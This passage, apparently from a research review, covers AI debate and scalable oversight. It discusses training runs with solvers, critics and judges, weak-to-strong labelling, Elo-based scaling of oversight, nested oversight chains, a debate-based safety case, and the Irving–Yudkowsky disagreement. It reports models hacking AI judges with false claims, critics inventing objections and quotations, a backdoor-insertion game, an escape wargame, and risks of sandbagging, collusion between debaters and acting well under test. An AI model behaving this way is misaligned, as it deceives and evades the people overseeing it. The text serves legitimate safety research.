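The solver reasoned that any combination of the first seven letters might remain and that letter 9 would come next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9 rather than one, and the correct total is 704. The solver's text included remarks that the critic, called Bob, "can't find flaws" and that the judge would find the argument easy to follow, although no critic had read it. The judge repeated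 the solver's reasoning and accepted the answer.

Tricks that exploit a judge's weaknesses probably spread because they work on almost any problem. Rewards differed much less between training problems and new ones with an AI judge than with verified answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less from problem to problem than the mathematics does, so learning to exploit them generalises more easily.

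Two simpler remedies did not help. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, judge hacking set in sooner. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

### What the critic added

In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It correctly showed that a certain sum couldn't be less than about 3.62, then calculated its answer as if the sum could equal that limit. The critic objected that no allowed numbers give a sum that low. The judge checked the algebra, agreed and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution, and the judge worked through the steps and dismissed the objection.

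Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, because its reward of 1 − r outweighed its instructions to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues accept this, comparing the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. They think a lying critic does no harm if the solver still learns to be right, because developers keep only the solver's first answer.

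A more serious limit is that the critic struggled to persuade the judge of the truth. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic for it to learn from. This result suggests that a critic may struggle to convey what it knows even when it recognises errors better than the judge does, which is the condition under which Elasky and colleagues had suggested debate works.

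The critic helped more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its written verdicts to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the solver trained alone did worst, debate with a critique did better, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal did best. With the rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as when it trained with a critic and the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help. Both versions of debate trained two roles, so slower learning is less likely to explain the difference between them with the weaker judge.

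The speeches were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with accusations and text in capital letters. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. Training overrode this instruction with or without a critic, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes. With the critic, peak accuracy was higher and the judge stayed more reliable. This is a mild test, since a model that follows an instruction to deceive may be easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

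### A critic that wins too often

Debate worked in these runs only because the researchers limited the critic. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right and wrong answers earn almost the same reward, so the solver can learn little from it.

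Kenton and colleagues told the critic to use no more than 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Training went similarly with all three limits, although with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers believe that without such restrictions, debate training will by default teach a model to hack the judge. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. But a word limit also constrains honest criticism, and a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

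Another team trained debaters in 2026 on MATH, a set of easier competition problems. The solver was Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The solver became more accurate when trained with a critic than when trained against the judge alone, though less accurate than when trained with verified answers. In a version with a rebuttal, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then call it wrong in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

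The solver could improve while the judge got worse because training compared each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge first accepts 80 percent of right solutions and 50 percent of wrong ones, and later accepts 40 percent and 10 percent. Right solutions still earn 0.3 more on average than wrong ones. If the judge rejected every solution, that difference would disappear.

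The team blamed the rules of the game, under which the critic spoke last, always gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and had no incentive to be honest. Kenton and colleagues point instead to the choice of task. Qwen had nearly mastered MATH before training, so the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, on which their model still had much room to improve as both solver and critic.

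The rules alone can't explain the difference, because Kenton and colleagues' critic was also rewarded only for rejections and spoke last in the main runs, yet their judge remained reliable. Task difficulty can't be the whole explanation either, since their critic dominated when it had no word limit. The experiments also used different models and training methods. The MATH results come from a single random seed, and the debate instructions received more effort than the baseline instructions. No experiment has yet varied the word limit and task difficulty separately.

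The judges in all the 2026 training runs were models. Kenton and colleagues consider this realistic, because people can't read millions of tokens of an AI agent's work quickly enough to supply rewards. They expect current models to judge the next generation while people design the rules and audit the results. These runs therefore don't show which tricks a critic would learn if the judges were people, or whether a word limit would be enough to contain those tricks.

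### Training a prover and an estimator

In prover–estimator debate, the second player estimates probabilities instead of attacking the solution. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models for this game on QuALITY questions. A stronger model checked the last subclaim of each debate in place of a person. The researchers trained the estimator to match the stronger model's verdicts, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

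None of the assumptions behind the theory held up:

| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are accurate | Its errors fluctuated widely, with no consistent improvement |
| The subclaims form a stable argument | They drifted away from the original claim |
| The prover learns its best strategy | It barely changed, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero |
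| The final check is reliable | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou conclude that even when a game has the right incentives, ordinary training may be unable to find the strategies those incentives favour, a possibility the theory leaves open.

The researchers also argue that the failure was structural rather than a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Most of the experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model. A run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training and also showed little learning. In a sample transcript from a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with one another, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent even though it could read the story. If a prover can't split a claim sensibly, its debates can't test whether honest arguments beat dishonest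 ones. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was meant to solve.

### Debate as a source of better labels

Debate can also help earlier in training, when a weak model labels the examples from which a stronger one will learn. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, added debate to an experiment designed by Burns and colleagues. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argued for three turns over whether an answer was correct. A 7-billion-parameter model then learned to classify answers from these transcripts, using correct labels. The researchers trained four such weak models on different debates, averaged their predictions to label new examples, and trained the strong model on those labels.

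| Task | Student's accuracy with ordinary weak labels (%) | With debate (%) | With correct labels (%) | Gap recovered, without and with debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 44.1 → 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 51.3 → 69.2 |
| Everyday reasoning | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 30.4 → 56.5 |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35.0 → 70.0 |

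Debate improved results on all four tasks, but by only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. The shares of the gap recovered look large because the weak model was already within 4 points of the ceiling on every task. On the preference task, even the student trained on correct labels scored near chance, so recovering 70 percent of that gap means little. Some of the gain may come from averaging four weak models rather than from the debates.

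Unlike a judge in reinforcement learning, the weak models in this experiment had correct answers to learn from, so they could learn which debate arguments to trust. Lang and colleagues did not train the debaters to win, and they fixed the labels before training the strong model, so neither the debaters nor the strong model could learn through training to find arguments that fool the weak models.

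## What the experiments say about wider gaps

Lang and colleagues' weak models scored within 4 points of the best result the strong model could reach. A person supervising a system far beyond human ability would be much further behind. Researchers can't test that case yet, but they can measure how oversight changes as the gap grows and ask whether the trend is likely to continue.

### Help, better help and a wider gap

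Three questions are easy to confuse here, and each needs a different experiment.

| Question | What researchers have to vary |
|---|---|
| Does help make the judge more accurate? | Whether the judge gets help |
| Does the judge become more accurate as the helper improves? | The helper's skill, with the same judge and the same answers to check |
| Does the judge stay accurate as the gap widens? | The strength of the supervised system and the difficulty of its work, with the same judge |

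Most experiments with human judges test whether help works at only one gap between judge and AI. Khan and colleagues found that people answered correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent of the time without help. This result is no reason to expect the same gain with other debaters or harder questions.

Critics are the simplest way to test whether better helpers improve judgements, because researchers can improve the critic without changing the answers. In debate, the helper is also the system under supervision, so changing one changes the other. Judges became more accurate as Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive, but the stories and questions stayed the same, so the work did not become harder to judge.

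A few experiments widened the gap. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less from the same small supervisor. In the prover–verifier game, training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. Both results suggest a limit to how wide the gap can be, though neither experiment involved debate.

Other researchers widened the gap by using weaker judges. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate than it was alone. Unlike such a small model, a person supervising a superhuman system would follow most arguments and get lost only in the hardest ones, so help such as debate might affect the person's accuracy differently.

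### Rating both sides of the game

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees, and varied the strength of both. They paired models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o. Each model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each. As in Khan and colleagues' debate tournament, the difference between the two sides' ratings predicts which side wins.

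The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, g. For g they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, which comes from users' votes between pairs of replies. They expected a model's rating in a game to depend on g in this way:

- Below some ability g₁, the model can't play the game at all, and its rating stays at a minimum, E₁.
- Between g₁ and g₂, the rating rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁).
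- Above g₂, the model plays as well as anyone can, so more ability adds nothing. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw.

The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. If the overseer's slope is steeper than the overseen model's, oversight gets easier as both improve together.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings roughly followed the expected shape.

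In the debate game, the judge oversaw the debating models. The debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers, the judge's rating rose with its general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both ratings were mostly flat.

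A flat rating for the debaters means a given judge did about as well with strong debaters as with weak ones. This is the most direct evidence so far on how debate responds to a wider gap between judge and debaters, and it is mildly encouraging. A likely reason is that a more skilful dishonest debater also faced a more skilful opponent.

The rating would also stay flat if judges ignored the debates and answered from their own knowledge. TruthfulQA has no hidden text, and more capable judges know more of the answers. The similar result on QuALITY counts against this explanation, since the judge couldn't read the stories. But with only 20 questions and one debate per question, chance could move a judge's measured accuracy by about 20 points in either direction, and fitting the ratings to many pairs of models removes only part of that error.

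### Nested oversight

If one model can't oversee another that is much stronger, a chain of models might. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Recursive reward modelling relies on the same idea.

Engels and colleagues calculated when a chain should work. In the simplest case, one point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and A the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides are equally able. The chance that every step succeeds is then

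P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

For a gap of 1,000 points, the formula gives:

| Steps | Success with no advantage (%) | Success with a 400-point advantage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 10 | Less than 0.01 | 19 |

Splitting the gap into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds more steps that must succeed, so it helps only if the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally able. Even with a 400-point advantage and the best number of steps, this chain fails three times in four.

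The researchers then estimated success for four games at a gap of 400 points, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them. In the code game, a reviewer looks for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that another model has added to a program. In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping while another model narrates.

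| Game | How ratings changed with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both rose, the overseer's faster | 13.5 |
| Debate | The overseer's rose, the debaters' stayed flat | 51.7 |
| Backdoor code | Both rose, the overseen model's faster | 10.0 |
| Wargame | The overseer's rose, the overseen model's stayed mostly flat | 9.4 |

In an ordinary Elo contest, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins 1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) of the time, or about 9 percent. So on Chatbot Arena, users would prefer the weaker model's reply in about one comparison out of 11. Debate's 51.7 percent can't be compared directly with that figure, because random choices win half of all debates but almost never win the other three games. The estimate for debate is less than 2 percentage points above guessing.

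The estimate for a 400-point gap is also an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were 274 points apart. The Chatbot Arena scale depends on human judges, so it would stop measuring ability once people could no longer tell which of two answers was better.

The code game shows how a slope can mislead. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. The reviewer was no less likely to notice a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it. Once every model can write a working backdoor, stronger models will lose this advantage, and the slope may change.

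The formula for a chain also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy when its overseer wins. In the debate game, winning means the judge picked the right answer to one question, which doesn't guarantee that the debaters will be honest about the next. But training uses thousands of verdicts, and a judge who is right 60 percent of the time can still teach a model a lot if the errors are random. The chance of winning one game could therefore be higher or lower than the chance that a whole round of training succeeds.

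Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. If all the models in a chain share a blind spot, one error can pass through every step. If an early model is secretly untrustworthy, it can help its successors avoid detection. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

Earlier experiments give mixed evidence. Burns and colleagues got better results on chess when a small model supervised a somewhat larger one, which then supervised a still larger one. In the book experiment by Wu and colleagues, mistakes in the lower summaries carried into the higher ones. Neither experiment used a chain of debaters. The models that Engels and colleagues tested followed instructions and did not learn from the overseer's verdicts.

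### Why a trend might not continue

In hidden-text experiments, the expert can read a story that the judge can't see, and can close this gap in knowledge by quoting from it. The gap can't grow much because a story holds a limited amount of information, whereas a system's advantage over the judge in reasoning has no such limit. The finding that persuasive debaters help judges comes mainly from hidden-text experiments, so it may not apply when the system reasons better than the judge.

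Using weaker models as judges creates another difficulty, because the judge and the stronger model probably learned from much of the same text. This can make oversight look too easy, since the judge already knows the concepts the stronger model uses. A person judging a new idea in physics might not know the concepts involved. It can also make oversight look too hard, because the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. In Zhou's experiments, for instance, judges from three model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. It isn't known which effect is larger.

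Researchers can score a judge only on questions with known answers. For most of these questions, someone has already found an argument or a test that people could follow. A critic can often show that a program is wrong by producing an input that breaks it, but there may be no such short objection to a bad plan for a ten-year research programme.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the original debate proposal, said he believes developers already train models on AI judgements of work that no program can check. He thinks this can work for a while but eventually fails.

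In most of these experiments, the model deceives because researchers assign it the wrong answer or tell it to hide a backdoor, and a model trained to be honest may do this badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the wargame so often that Engels and colleagues left it out. A model with its own reasons to deceive might be better at it, and might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The rule that one debater gains what the other loses discourages this only if the debaters care mainly about winning.

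Current debates may also be too short to reveal obfuscated arguments, which hide a flaw among so many steps that neither side can find it. In the interview, Irving said that models lose accuracy after a few exchanges, while people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. Irving has written elsewhere that later oversight experiments, with or without debate, were too underpowered to detect the problem. Those experiments rarely report obfuscated arguments, but this is therefore weak evidence that stronger models won't use them.

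Training can make all of these problems worse. Irving gives the example of a Go program that trains against one opponent of fixed strength, learns moves that exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. The lone solver in the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues similarly exploited its judge. Adding a critic delayed this, but those experiments used only one pairing of models. Repeating them with a series of stronger models, harder problems and the same judge would test much more directly whether debate still works as the gap widens.

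### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched one for a model trained by debate. Readers can use this sketch to check how much of the argument the experiments support.

The sketch describes an AI agent that does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. The questions don't call for value judgements, where people's biases are likely to be stronger. A separate version of the model checks each paper through repeated debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

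The argument has four main claims: training has taught the model to play the debate game well, playing well means giving correct answers with only a small share of errors, that share stays small while the model is in use, and errors this rare can't cause unacceptable harm. The table breaks these claims into the premises that matter most.

| Premise | Support in the sketch | Relevant experiments |
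|---|---|---|
| Good debaters can exist without unrealistic computing power | A mathematical proof | None |
| Training finds them | Signs that further training adds little, and theory about simpler games | The 2026 training runs, with mixed results |
| The model doesn't hold back during training | Early ideas for tests | None |
| A short debate reaches the same verdict as examining every argument | A proof for a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments | The physics debates between people, which revealed the problem |
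| Small errors in judgement don't change the conclusion | None yet | Guan and Hou's small models, which failed to build stable arguments |
| People's judgements contain few systematic errors | Trial debates, still to be run | The experiments with human judges |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training | None |
| A few errors can't do serious harm | Analysis of possible attacks, and limits on what the agent can do | None |

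The experiments are most informative about human judgement, but they seldom measure whether judges' errors are systematic, which the argument depends on. UK AISI expects random errors to average out over training, so the danger comes from errors that judges make consistently. Most studies report only the share of correct verdicts, which doesn't show whether the errors are random or systematic. UK AISI also acknowledges that nobody knows how low the rate of systematic error has to be.

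A judge who examined every argument might still reach the wrong conclusion, because some expert knowledge can't be argued step by step and a dishonest debater can shift the meaning of a word, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination can expose such shifts, but prover–estimator debate, the protocol UK AISI had in mind, doesn't include it.

Experiments provide the least evidence about whether a model would hold back during training by avoiding certain strategies so that they can't be reinforced. For example, it might never raise a particular objection, to keep people from learning about it. The reward would then level off as if training had finished. One test UK AISI suggests is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing about as well as it could.

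The claim about harm depends on how many errors the agent can make. If it takes 1,000 actions in a run and sabotaging the research would take 50 bad ones, an error rate of 1 percent allows about 10. Even if those errors are as harmful as possible, as UK AISI assumes, 10 are too few to sabotage the research.

However, if an average of 1 percent of actions are bad across 100 runs, every action in one of those runs could be bad. Frequent retraining is meant to correct the model soon after it starts to misbehave, and resetting the datacentre is meant to stop it from coordinating between runs. UK AISI notes that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

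UK AISI doesn't consider the argument strong with current techniques. It also wrote the sketch for a system that is not extremely superhuman and does tasks that would take a person one to three weeks. Where a single mistake could be disastrous, the last two premises fail, because retraining after the mistake would come too late. Supplying everything missing from the table would therefore justify using debate across a moderate capability gap, and the resulting system might then help with research on wider gaps.

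### Yudkowsky and Irving

Researchers disagree about whether that plan could work. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the problem of aligning superintelligent systems, is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything much like them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

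Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that using AI to solve alignment is circular. An AI would have to surpass the best human researchers to find a solution, and people can't trust such an AI until alignment is already solved. A human-level AI would be safer but wouldn't succeed. By this argument, the early models in a nested oversight chain are too weak to solve the problem, and the later ones are too dangerous to rely on.

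One reply is that the work may not require an AI smarter than any human genius, because many agents might make enough progress together if developers could trust them with ordinary research tasks. UK AISI's sketch is about this kind of agent. The reply fails if the problem needs a single insight that no amount of ordinary research would produce.

Although Irving disagrees, he told 80,000 Hours that none of the methods people now use definitely works at scale and that there is no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also expects a sharp change when models pass human level, because all the existing evidence comes from models below that level.

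Irving hopes that good behaviour could sustain itself. As models improve, they do more to supervise their own training. A model that starts out close enough to behaving well may guide the next round of training towards still better behaviour, but if it starts too far away, each round may make its behaviour worse. Irving thinks both outcomes are possible, and that some training methods may have no good outcome at all.

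Irving also thinks researchers can study some of the obstacles before superintelligent systems exist. They can design small experiments around a single obstacle, or build a mathematical model of a stronger system and try to prove whether a method works on it. He expects AI to speed up the mathematical work in particular, because a computer can check a proof. But a proof is useful only if its assumptions hold in practice, and Guan and Hou found that training small models on prover–estimator debate met none of the assumptions they examined.

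The existing experiments can't settle whether self-supervision would improve or worsen behaviour. The runs by Kenton and colleagues show that a critic can keep a judge useful for longer during one round of training, but not what would happen if the model trained in each round became the judge for the next.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop both debate and iterated amplification, is also doubtful about current methods. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution as they rapidly improve, a step that Yudkowsky considers circular.
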